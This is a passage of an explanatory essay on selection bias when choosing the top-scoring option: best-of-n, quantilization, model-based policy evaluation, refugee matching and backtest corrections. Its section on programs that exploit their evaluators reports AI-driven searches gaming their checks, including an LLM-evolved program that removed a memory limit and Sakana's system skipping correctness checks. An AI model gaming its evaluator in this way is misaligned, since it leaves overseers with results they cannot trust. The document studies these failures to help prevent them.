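She therefore needs some measurements of real performance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for best-of-n that uses a calibration set, a sample of answers with both a score and a true reward. The method replaces each score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If n answers are drawn, the rank of the highest-scoring one has the probability density n × u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. Weighting the true rewards by this density gives the expected true reward for any n, so she can solve for the n at which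 it stops rising.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward fall as the score rose among the top-scoring answers. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a tuned method that picks an answer at random but favours high scores. Even when they changed the rewards of only the top 5 percent of answers, the tuned method earned about 10 percent more true reward once n reached about 50.

They also present a theorem that any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point, but this is too strong as stated. When good and bad rules were equally likely to exploit the planner's flaw, her expected performance rose, fell and rose again, and it would still do so if extreme values were cut off to make everything bounded. The theorem's conclusion holds if real performance first rises and then falls as the score increases. Without that assumption, an analyst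 who finds one turning point can't be sure it is the best place to stop.

Calibration also requires many real trials when flaws are rare, and the planner uses a simulator because she can't run that many. If one rule in 1,000 exploits a flaw, she would have to try about 3,000 randomly chosen rules on a real river to have a 95 percent chance of including even one that does.

### Choosing at random among the best

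Another remedy is to keep the wide search but pick a candidate at random from the top fraction q by score, such as the best tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this method, called *quantilization*, for a 2016 workshop. She was concerned with goals that leave out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI system that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The method applies equally to flaws in a simulator.

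Its guarantee is simple to derive. In a blind pick from N candidates, each has a probability of 1/N. A quantilizer picks from only qN of them, so no candidate's probability exceeds 1/(qN), which is 1/q times as large. Therefore, for any kind of harm,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a blind pick

The planner can rely on this without knowing what the harm is or which candidates cause it. In her example, a blind pick loses an average of 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points to the flaw, so a pick from the top tenth loses at most 0.05 points on average.

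If she has 1,000 candidates and picks at random from the top 10 percent, her expected real performance is 0.73. It is 0.81 with the top 5 percent and about 0.58 with the top 1 percent, compared with −2.6 for the top scorer. But picking at random lowers performance when the simulator has no flaw. In that case, a random pick from the top 10 percent averages 0.78, while the top scorer averages 1.45.

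If the search stops after ten randomly drawn candidates, choosing the best of them does at most ten times the expected harm of a blind pick, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But the quantilizer earns 0.73 and the best of ten only 0.63, because the best of so few is sometimes a mediocre rule. The quantilizer gets this advantage by scoring many more candidates.

AI developers commonly limit KL divergence when they train a language model against a reward model, but that limit does not give this guarantee. KL divergence is an average, so a small value still allows a few rare actions to become far more likely than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have heavy tails, a system can raise its average score without limit, with almost no KL divergence, by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally doing something with an enormous score.

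Quantilization depends on harmful candidates being rare in the original pool. *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes the chance of an extreme action as tiny, but this is true only if such actions are much rarer than the fraction q. If one in ten of the planner's rules exploited the flaw, nearly all of the top tenth would exploit it. This could easily happen if she generated her candidates by repeatedly modifying the rules that scored highest in the same simulator.

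## When the winner exploits errors in the simulator

Random error caused the planner's 23-point overstatement, so longer tests would have reduced it. Simulator error, the b(i) in her scores, is present in every simulated year, so simulating more years does not reduce it.

Suppose her simulator errors also follow a bell curve across the 1,000 rules, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and are unrelated to how good the rules really are. With 100 simulated years per rule, the top score averages 156, but the rule with that score really earns 119. With 10,000 years per rule, the random error almost disappears, and the winner scores 146 but really earns 123. The overstatement is again 23 points, but this time it comes from the simulator's errors, so more runs will not reduce it.

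She would also have trouble noticing it. Her shrinkage formula needs the size of the error, which she estimated from the variation between a rule's simulated years. After 10,000 years, she would estimate an error of only 1 point. She would then attribute nearly all the differences in score to real differences between the rules, and leave the 146 almost uncorrected. Testing the winner on new weather from the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it would score about 146 there too.

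### An accurate model that picks the worst action

The simulator is often a statistical model fitted to past records. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study analysts who use such a model to choose a strategy and then use a model again to predict its gain. Their simplest example has a single decision, a number t between 0 and 1, which could be how far to open a gate. The real result rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. If the graph has a peak of 100 at t = 0.99, its right side is almost vertical.

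The analyst has unlimited records without any noise, spread evenly over all values of t, and fits a straight line through zero:

predicted result = β × t

The best-fitting β is the average of t times the result, divided by the average of t². Here that is 33.17 divided by 1/3, or 99.5.

For any t up to 0.99, the line is off by at most 1.5 points. Over the whole range, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 5.8, and it accounts for 96 percent of the variation in results. But the line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts 99.5 and the real result is 0, compared with an average of 50 for a t chosen at random.

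More records can't help, because the analyst already has an unlimited number. A second model fitted to separate records would be the same line, so it would also predict 99.5. Moving the peak to 0.999 cuts the typical error to 1.8, but the line then predicts 99.95 for an action that still yields 0.

As with the planner's rare flaw, the damage depends on how widely the analyst searches. If she draws n values of t at random and adopts the one with the highest predicted result, the real result averages 10,000 × (1 − 0.99^n)/(n + 1).

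| Values of t tried | Average prediction for the winner | Average real result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 87 |
| 100 | 99 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 10 |

The real result is best with 14 values. The line is a useful guide up to that number, but with more values the search lands more and more often in the last hundredth of the range, where the line is wrong.

Few real systems have a cliff like this, and Bastani and colleagues say they needed one only because their example has a single input. A model that uses people's age, education and nationality has many rare combinations of inputs. It can be badly wrong about some of them while its average error stays small.

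### When the model is correctly specified

The second example of Bastani and colleagues uses a model that can represent the truth exactly, so the analyst's choice of model is not to blame, as it could be when a straight line had to represent a tent. The problem comes from *regularization*, the common practice of penalizing large coefficients so that limited data do not produce wild estimates.

An agency sends each person to town A or town B. Every person has a characteristic x, which follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The outcome is b × x plus noise in both towns, so the choice of town makes no difference. The fitted model still allows for a difference. It has one coefficient for the effect of x in either town and another for an additional effect in town B. The correct values are b and 0.

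Almost everyone in the records went to town B, so the records make it clear that the two coefficients add up to b, but contain very little information about how to divide b between them. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is b² if the first coefficient is b and the second is 0, but only b²/2 if each is b/2. It therefore splits b almost equally, and in the fitted model x matters about half as much in town A as in town B.

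For people with a negative x, town A now looks better, because the model predicts only half the disadvantage there. The analyst sends them to town A and everyone else to town B. The model predicts an average gain of b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2 × b, but the real gain is zero.

Using separate data for choosing and evaluating helps against random error, because the second model's random errors are unrelated to the choices made with the first. But it does not fix this problem. The penalty pushes both models towards the same equal split, so the second model predicts nearly the same gain. Both models also look accurate on new records, since hardly any of those come from town A.

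Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of records grows, the model's prediction error can shrink to zero and separately fitted models can converge, while the false gain stays above about 0.13 × b. Their proof assumes that town A's share of the records shrinks as the dataset grows and that the penalty stays fairly strong. If the share were fixed and the penalty faded, the false gain would eventually disappear. An analyst with a large dataset who tuned the penalty for accuracy would probably choose a weaker one, which would remove much of the bias. So the theorem shows that accuracy, stability and separate data do not guarantee an unbiased estimate, but it does not show how often ordinary regularized models go wrong.

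### How researchers check their predicted gains

To find out how common the practice is, Bastani and colleagues surveyed *Management Science*, which published Smith and Winkler's paper on the optimizer's curse in 2006. A keyword search of papers from 2015 to 2024 returned 875 results. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and selected 111, which the researchers read themselves. They kept 55 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement.

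Of those 55 papers, 53 evaluated the new strategy with a model, and 35 of the 53 used the same model that had chosen it. The most common justification was the model's accuracy (25 papers), followed by its stability (19). Only four fitted the evaluation model to separate data. Nine reported confidence intervals for the improvement, but none adjusted the intervals to account for having optimized the strategy first.

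The survey covers one journal, and it counts papers exposed to the bias without measuring the bias. Some of the 53 papers may have reported gains that are about right, but in most cases we can't tell because nobody tried the strategy in practice.

### The refugee-matching dispute

Researchers later checked one such case, refugee resettlement. In 2018, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and others proposed a method for deciding where to settle newly arrived refugees. A model trained on past arrivals predicts each person's chance of finding work in each location, and an optimizer fills the available places to maximize predicted employment. Their study and a later one by Narges Ahani and colleagues estimated employment gains of 22 to 75 percent, in both cases from a model's own predictions.

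Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American setting in which no assignment could do better than another. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one depending on the person and one on the location, so a good location helped everyone equally. When all the places are full, every assignment has the same expected employment, because the personal and location numbers add up to the same total.

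They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new ones among 43 locations, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. Gradient-boosted decision trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, predicted a gain of around 60 percent. Two other types of model predicted smaller false gains. Ahani's group had checked its result by refitting the model to random resamples of the training data. In the simulation, much of the false gain remained after this check for two of the three types. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the types by these results, because the order changed when they altered the simulation.

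The simulation shows that this way of evaluating a strategy can produce a large estimated gain when there is none. Bastani and colleagues state that it does not show the original matching algorithms were ineffective. If some refugees do better in particular places, for example because of their language, the same models could find those matches, and part or all of the predicted gain would be real. The simulation contains no such matches, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the predicted gain is real.

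The original researchers saw the criticism before publication and responded with new estimates. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used *inverse probability weighting*, which needs no model of employment. It uses the actual outcomes of only those refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. A refugee who had a 2 percent chance of going to that location counts fifty times, to stand in for similar people who went elsewhere. The method is sound if the agency's placements were effectively random, which Bansak and colleagues argue they were. The estimates can be noisy, however, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate the result.

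They also used a combined method that starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the actual outcomes of the same matched refugees. The table gives some of their estimates of the gain in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Without the algorithm, about 34 percent of the refugees found work.

| Data and models | Model's prediction | Combined method | Weighting only |
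|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Original study, small locations merged | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| 2016 arrivals, new models | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, small locations merged | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. Their estimates suggest that at least some of the gain was real. All of them are positive, and the model's prediction was higher than the combined estimate in only three of the ten set-ups. But the set-ups reuse the same two groups of refugees, so they are far from ten independent tests. For the original data and models, the combined method's interval includes both no gain and a gain of 23 points, so the prediction of 13.2 could still have been several points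 too high.

Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data". There are enough records to fit a model that passes the usual checks, but too few for a precise estimate without a model. A biased prediction can then look more convincing than an unbiased estimate because it has less visible noise.

The two groups also disagree about regularization. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it protected their estimates by flattening the predictions, so that the models understated how well refugees would do in their best locations. In the example with two towns, regularization flattened the predictions for town A only, which created a false difference between the towns. Either can happen, depending on the method. A method that pulls the predictions for all locations towards each other will tend to understate the gain from matching, but one that fits each location separately and flattens the predictions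 most where records are scarce can show a gain that does not exist.

#### A randomized trial

In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) have since reported a direct test of the approach on 2,000 refugee cases, each a family or a single person, that the Swiss migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. A random draw decided whether the placement officer saw the algorithm's recommended canton or one drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which it was.

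Over the first three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3 percent of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95 percent interval: 0.05 to 4.33), so it seems to help, although the interval barely excludes zero.

The 2018 study had predicted a much larger gain for Switzerland, with employment rising from 15 to 26 percent by the end of the third year. The closest figure in the trial is employment in the 36th month, which rose by 4.6 points from 44.8 percent. That is a little under half of the predicted 11 points, but selection bias is not the only possible explanation for the shortfall. The deployed algorithm had to spread each nationality evenly over the cantons, used fewer facts about each person and placed people one at a time, while the 2018 prediction assumed none of these limits.

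For a fairer comparison, Bansak and colleagues took the deployed model's predictions for the placements that refugees in the trial actually received. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, it predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked, and the real gain was 3.9. It also predicted a gain for those placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial found no clear effect. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic. The model was trained on data from earlier years, and its ranking of cantons was almost unrelated to who found work in those two years. The researchers did not plan the split by year in advance, so this explanation is plausible but less secure than the overall result. If it is right, the same method produced a poor simulator in the first period and a good one in the second. The researchers retrained the model on the newest records about every three months, but it predicted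 employment over three years, so even the newest complete outcomes came from people placed at least three years earlier.

### Programs that exploit their evaluators

The planner draws her rules at random, so she finds a flaw only by luck. An evolutionary search is much better at finding flaws. It keeps the candidates with the highest scores, makes altered copies of them, tests the copies and repeats. If a flaw slightly raises a candidate's score, the search makes many altered copies of that candidate, and some of them gain more from the flaw.

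Researchers in the field have known this for decades, mostly through stories they told each other. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from 90 submissions. One group describes searches that exploited previously unknown bugs, including one in the time step of a physics simulator. Such simulators advance time in short steps, and if the steps are too long, calculation errors can add energy to a moving body. The collection isn't a measure of how common such failures are, because people submitted cases that had surprised them. Still, Lehman and colleagues describe these surprises as routine, and note that researchers usually fix the bug and never publish the story.

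Newer systems use a language model to write the altered copies, so the candidates can be whole programs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that save memory when a language model processes a long text. Each program chose which stored items to keep, and an evaluator scored how well the language model still worked. Two of four runs ended with a score of 95.6, the same as when nothing is discarded. The researchers counted the stored items and found that the two winning programs had kept everything. The evaluator had never checked the number of items kept against the limit.

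The change was in a part of the program that a comment had marked as off limits, but the standard instructions to the language model did not mention the markers. One of many small edits to the code removed the limit, and the evaluator gave that edit a very high score, which is enough to explain the result without any intent to cheat.

In an earlier case, the company Sakana AI announced that a similar search had found large speed-ups for programs that run on graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts raised concerns when they could not confirm the speed-ups. The company then acknowledged that its system had found a weakness in the evaluation code and, in a number of cases, had used it to avoid the check for correct results.

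Because of these experiences, designing the evaluator, the program that checks the candidates, has become a large part of the work. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve, a program-writing search system from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems and concluded that the choice of evaluator strongly affects the quality of the results. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related system, tells users to write an "unhackable" evaluator by hand and to cover unusual cases. This advice is sensible but hard to follow completely, because the search tries programs that people haven't thought of, and these may exploit loopholes that nobody guarded against.

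### Is a more accurate simulator always a better one?

If a simulator is nearly right about every single candidate, the strategy it picks must be nearly the best. Suppose no score is off by more than δ, and again let "top" be the strategy with the highest score and "best" the one with the highest real performance. Then

J(top) ≥ Ĵ(top) − δ ≥ Ĵ(best) − δ ≥ J(best) − 2δ

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the winner's simulated score is at least as high as the best strategy's. Regret is therefore at most 2δ and the overstatement at most δ, however many candidates there are. Reducing the simulator's largest error always lowers both bounds.

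But modellers usually report an average error, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In the tent example the average error is small and the largest error is 99.5. A simulator with a smaller average error can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose a second analyst models the tent crudely, with a peak at 0.9 and a height of only 60. Her typical error is about 26, more than four times that of the straight line. Yet she would choose t = 0.9, which yields 91 rather than the 60 she forecasts, while an analyst using the straight line would choose t = 1, which yields 0.

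*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for controllers trained in simulation, such as those for robots. The paper calls it *objective mismatch*, because engineers build the simulator to predict well but use it to find a controller that performs well. The best controller in the simulator is also the best in reality if, in every situation, the same action has the highest long-run value in both. The simulator's values can still be wrong. For example, a simulator that underrated every action by 50 points would meet this condition.

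According to Anand and colleagues, the mismatch can persist even with plenty of data, because fitting a simulator for accuracy ignores which details matter for the decision. They consider the mismatch most important in strongly random systems with sudden changes in cost. The planner's reservoir is such a system. A simulator that predicts the water level to within a few centimetres on most days, but misses the few days when the water reaches the top of the dam, could have a very low average error and still favour rules that cause floods.

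Their remedy is to train a controller in the simulator, try it in the real setting, and then change the simulator's parameters in whatever direction would have produced a controller that performed better there. Many parameter settings may lead to equally good controllers, and among these the engineer can choose the one that also predicts most accurately.

Anand and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only on simple examples in which the "real" setting was itself a simulation. The method also requires repeated real-world trials, which people use simulators to avoid. And a simulator adjusted this way may be right about little except which strategy is best. If the planner's utility later asked her how much water her rule would deliver, or wanted to compare several rules other than the best one, she would again need a simulator that predicts accurately.

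## Correcting the winner's score by calculation

The planner can always simulate more weather, but an investment firm has only one history of market prices. Finance researchers have therefore worked out corrections that use only the results an analyst already has and the number of strategies tried.

A *backtest* simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. Its usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, the strategy's average return in excess of a safe investment's, such as a government note's, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. To turn a daily ratio into an annual one, analysts multiply it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, about 252.

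### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a strategy is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over y years of prices, its measured annual ratio roughly follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. If an analyst tests N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best, its measured ratio averages k(N)/√y, where k(N) is again the average of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. With one year of prices and ten strategies, the best measured ratio averages about 1.5.

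Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use this result to ask how long a backtest should be. Let S be a Sharpe ratio that would impress an investor. Setting k(N)/√y equal to S and solving for y gives the *minimum backtest length*:

y = (k(N)/S)²

In their example, an analyst with five years of prices and a target of S = 1 should try no more than 45 strategies. Their approximation gives k(45) = 2.236, which squared is 5.0. The exact value, about 2.21, gives 4.9 years, so the limit of 45 is about right.

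| Strategies tried | Average best Sharpe ratio over five years | Minimum backtest length for S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 1.8 years |
| 45 | 0.99 | 4.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 10.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 24 years |

A backtest of the minimum length is not safe, because at that length the best of the worthless strategies scores S on average. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that an analyst who exceeds 45 tries is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1. That overstates the odds, because the best of 45 such strategies has about a 44 percent chance of exceeding 1 over five years, and the chance passes 50 percent at 55 tries.

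The formula also assumes that the strategies are independent, but real candidates overlap. In another of their examples, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. The versions differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggered a sale, and whether the rule bet on rising or falling prices. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although no rule can predict random prices. A standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1 percent chance that the true ratio was below zero.

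If the 8,800 versions had been independent, the best one's ratio would have averaged about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is typical for the best of about 100 independent strategies. One run gives only a rough idea, but it suggests the effective number of tries was far below 8,800.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a test that allows for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. It compares the winner with a benchmark, the average Sharpe ratio of the best of N worthless strategies:

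SR₀ = D × k(N)

D is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. If the winner has a measured ratio SR over T returns, its deflated Sharpe ratio is

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Φ(v) is again the probability that one bell-curve draw falls below v. SR and SR₀ are per-period ratios, so they are daily if the returns are daily. The skewness g₃ is zero for symmetric returns and negative if large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis g₄ is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme returns are more common. With a single trial, k(1) is zero, so the benchmark is also zero.

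Analysts usually require a DSR of at least 0.95. The DSR is the probability that a strategy with a true ratio of exactly SR₀ would have scored lower than the winner did, which is different from the probability that the winner has real skill.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the test to a language model that proposed 100 strategies for trading large American stocks. His software logged every trial, 102 in all. On prices from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for simply holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The ratios of the trials had a standard deviation of about 0.48, and k(102) is about 2.5, which put the benchmark at 1.21. With five years of daily returns close to a bell curve, the formula reduces to

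DSR ≈ Φ( (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 ) = Φ(1.07) = 0.86

The strategy therefore failed. If Gencay had ignored the search and used a benchmark of zero, the result would have been above 0.999. Rare large losses would have lowered the DSR further, to about 0.82 with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks. Gencay takes this as support for the test, but the support is weak because the 95 percent interval for the strategy's ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14.

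The test does not account for simulator error. Gencay also tested a strategy that could see the next day's return, as a faulty backtest might allow. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35 and its DSR was 1.00.

Another correction, the *haircut Sharpe ratio*, converts the winner's ratio into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the strategy were worthless. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies this p-value by the number of trials and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that the reduction is not proportional. For a ten-year backtest chosen from 100 trials, a ratio of 1 falls to about 0.45, but a ratio of 2 falls only to about 1.76. The common rule of thumb of halving every backtested ratio therefore reduces very strong results too much and weak ones too little.

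### Counting the trials

All these corrections need N, which analysts often don't report. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) examined 75 papers that tested trading strategies based on language models. Seven papers adjusted a result for the number of tries, and another 23 stated a count. In 13 of those 23, the count was how many times the researchers had rerun one strategy with different random seeds, not how many strategies they had searched. Zhang, who sells research software in this field, used language models to classify the papers under rules he had fixed in advance. He has published the data so that others can check the counts.

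Even an honest analyst may not know N. She may have dropped ideas after a glance at a chart, or learned from colleagues which ideas fail on the same prices. One answer is to count every combination that the search could have included. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) counts 14,580, although its results table has only eight rows. k(N) grows so slowly that, for the same D, the benchmark would be only about 2.8 times as high with 14,580 trials as with eight, so a rough count is much better than none. The paper warns that using eight would understate the selection bias by three orders of magnitude, but that is true only of the number of trials.

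Counting correlated candidates as separate trials causes the opposite error, making the benchmark too high. A common remedy is to group trials whose returns move together and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduces 2,304 trials to nine groups this way. The strategy it tested had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, and the benchmark was 0.11, so its DSR was 0.40. With all 2,304 trials and the same D, the benchmark would have been about 0.25 and the DSR about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but in a closer case the choice of grouping method could change the result.

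### Does the test reject good strategies?

A strategy can fail the deflated Sharpe test and still be good. The rule the planner adopted is an example, if we measure scores from the average rule instead of from zero. With D taken from her 1,000 scores, the benchmark equals her average top score of 146, so the rule gets a DSR of 0.50, even though its real performance averages 23 points above a typical rule's.

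D includes real differences between the candidates as well as noise, but the benchmark is calculated as if all of it were luck. If she used only the standard deviation of the random error, which is 10, the benchmark would be 132 and the DSR 0.91. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses a noise-only figure for a different reason. Most of the trials in its log were not Sharpe ratios, so their spread was of no use.

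Even with the noise-only benchmark, the usual standard of 0.95 is stricter than a 5 percent false-positive rate. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies passes only if it scores at least 1.64 standard errors above the average for such a winner, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time.

A short history and a long list of trials can make the test impossible to pass. With 545 trials and 139 days of returns, the benchmark Sharpe ratio in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) suggests that true ratios are seldom much above 2.5 per year, so failing such a test reveals almost nothing about the strategy.

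More history helps, but slowly. A strategy with a true annual ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of returns before its average score lies two standard errors above zero, even if it was the only one tested. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) puts the requirement at 43 years for a ratio of 0.5 and 99.9 percent confidence.

Gencay's results include strategies that may have deserved to pass. He repeated a smaller version of his search five times, with 18 trials each. The five winners all came from the same family of strategies and had DSRs between 0.15 and 0.29. All five then made money from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, about the same as holding the stocks. Because the strategies were similar and traded in the same four years, they amount to little more than one success. Gencay regards a failed test as a lack of evidence, not proof that a strategy is worthless.

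### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask whether choosing the best backtest works better than choosing at random. Their method reuses the existing history:

1. Make a table with one row per day and one column for the returns of each strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, such as 16.
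3. Choose half of the blocks and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that winner among all the strategies on the other half.
5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) is the fraction of these splits in which the winner ranks below the median on the other half. If differences in score are due only to luck, the winner is as likely to rank below the median as above it, so the PBO should be around 50 percent. If one strategy really is much better than the others, the PBO should be close to zero.

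The PBO was 55 percent for the rule that Bailey and colleagues found in random prices. They then generated new prices with a real pattern by raising the average return in the first five days of each month. The best rule for these prices had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from random prices, but the PBO was only 13 percent. Although the method distinguished the two cases well, an analyst using the customary 5 percent cutoff, which Bailey and colleagues also mention, would have rejected the real pattern too.

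More history lowers the PBO. In one test, Bailey and colleagues used 99 strategies with a Sharpe ratio of zero and one with a ratio of 1. The PBO was 70 to 80 percent with 1,000 days of returns and 40 to 50 percent with 2,000. These figures are higher than luck alone would produce, because they had adjusted each strategy to have exactly the stated ratio over the whole history. A strategy with a ratio of zero that did well on one half therefore had to do badly on the other.

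Calculating the PBO requires the returns of every strategy tried, but no count of independent trials and no assumption about the shape of the returns. Leaving out failures changes the median, and adding hopeless strategies makes the winner's rank look better. Because the method uses only ranks, the PBO can also be misleadingly high or low. If all the strategies are good and nearly equal, it is high even though any of them would be a good choice. The best strategy from Gencay's search of 102 trials had a PBO of only 1 percent because, even after its advantage shrank, it still ranked above most of the others, which were mainly losing money.

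### How backtests held up later

In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms with their later results. The algorithms came from users of Quantopian, a company that ran an online platform for writing and testing them. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later results ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Each backtest measure explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in the corresponding later result, according to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. Wiecki and colleagues found that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms that users had backtested more often, as expected from selection bias.

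The low percentages are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem, because nine months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and nobody had selected or tuned anything, a five-year backtest would still explain only about 8 percent of the variation in the ratios measured over those nine months. Better evidence of overfitting is that algorithms with more backtesting had a larger gap between their backtested and later performance.

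Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) examined longer records for 215 strategies that 17 investment banks sold to clients. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2018), the backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. Sharpe ratios fell by at least half in every asset class, and only 18 of the 215 strategies did as well live as in their backtests. If the backtests had been unbiased and markets had not changed, about half should have done so.

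Such a large drop could have causes besides selection. Other investors may have copied the strategies and competed away the profits, or market conditions may have changed. Overfitting also inflates a backtest, even if the analyst tries only one strategy. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) studies the loss from overfitting separately and finds that it is larger for more complex strategies. Without records of how many strategies the banks tried, nobody can divide the drop among these causes.

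#### Strategies that use language models

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested two published systems, FinMem and FinAgent, in which a language model decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. The original FinMem paper had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023. A rerun over the same months gave 0.93 with one OpenAI model and 0.40 with another. Both still beat holding the shares, which had a ratio of −0.34.

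That advantage mostly disappeared in longer and broader tests. The table gives some of the Sharpe ratios for tests between 2004 and 2024.

| Stocks traded | FinMem | FinAgent | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Netflix | 0.29 | −0.51 | 0.62 |
| 91 stocks, picked at random | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The retest differs from the original study in more than the choice of period and stocks, so the drop from 2.68 does not measure selection bias alone. But one likely distortion favours the language models, because their training data probably covered many of these years, which should have improved their choices.

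The best strategy from Gencay's search with a second language model also performed badly after selection. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.44 on the prices used to select it and −0.33 on later prices.

Many published tests are too short to show whether the winning strategy is better than luck. In Zhang's audit, the median test covered 12 months, and about half of the papers deducted no trading costs. Only 13 papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and their median was 2.0. Over 12 months, the best of 28 independent worthless strategies would also have a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 on average.

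### Inference on winners

The deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether the winner has any skill, but a planner may also want to estimate how good it is. Shrinkage gives an estimate if she knows how real performance varies among her candidates. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) describes methods that do not require this knowledge.

Suppose the planner's top rule scores 146 and the runner-up 143, each with a random error of 10 points. The top rule would not have won if it had scored below 143, so given that it won, its score follows a bell curve with everything below 143 cut off. She can estimate the rule's real performance by finding the value that would put the median of this cut-off curve at 146. That value is about 125, close to the 123 she got from shrinkage. This kind of estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

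The method's weakness is that its estimate depends heavily on the runner-up's score. If the second-best rule had scored 136, the estimate would be 143. If it had scored 145, the estimate would be 78, far below the average rule. A confidence interval calculated the same way becomes extremely wide when the top scores are close.

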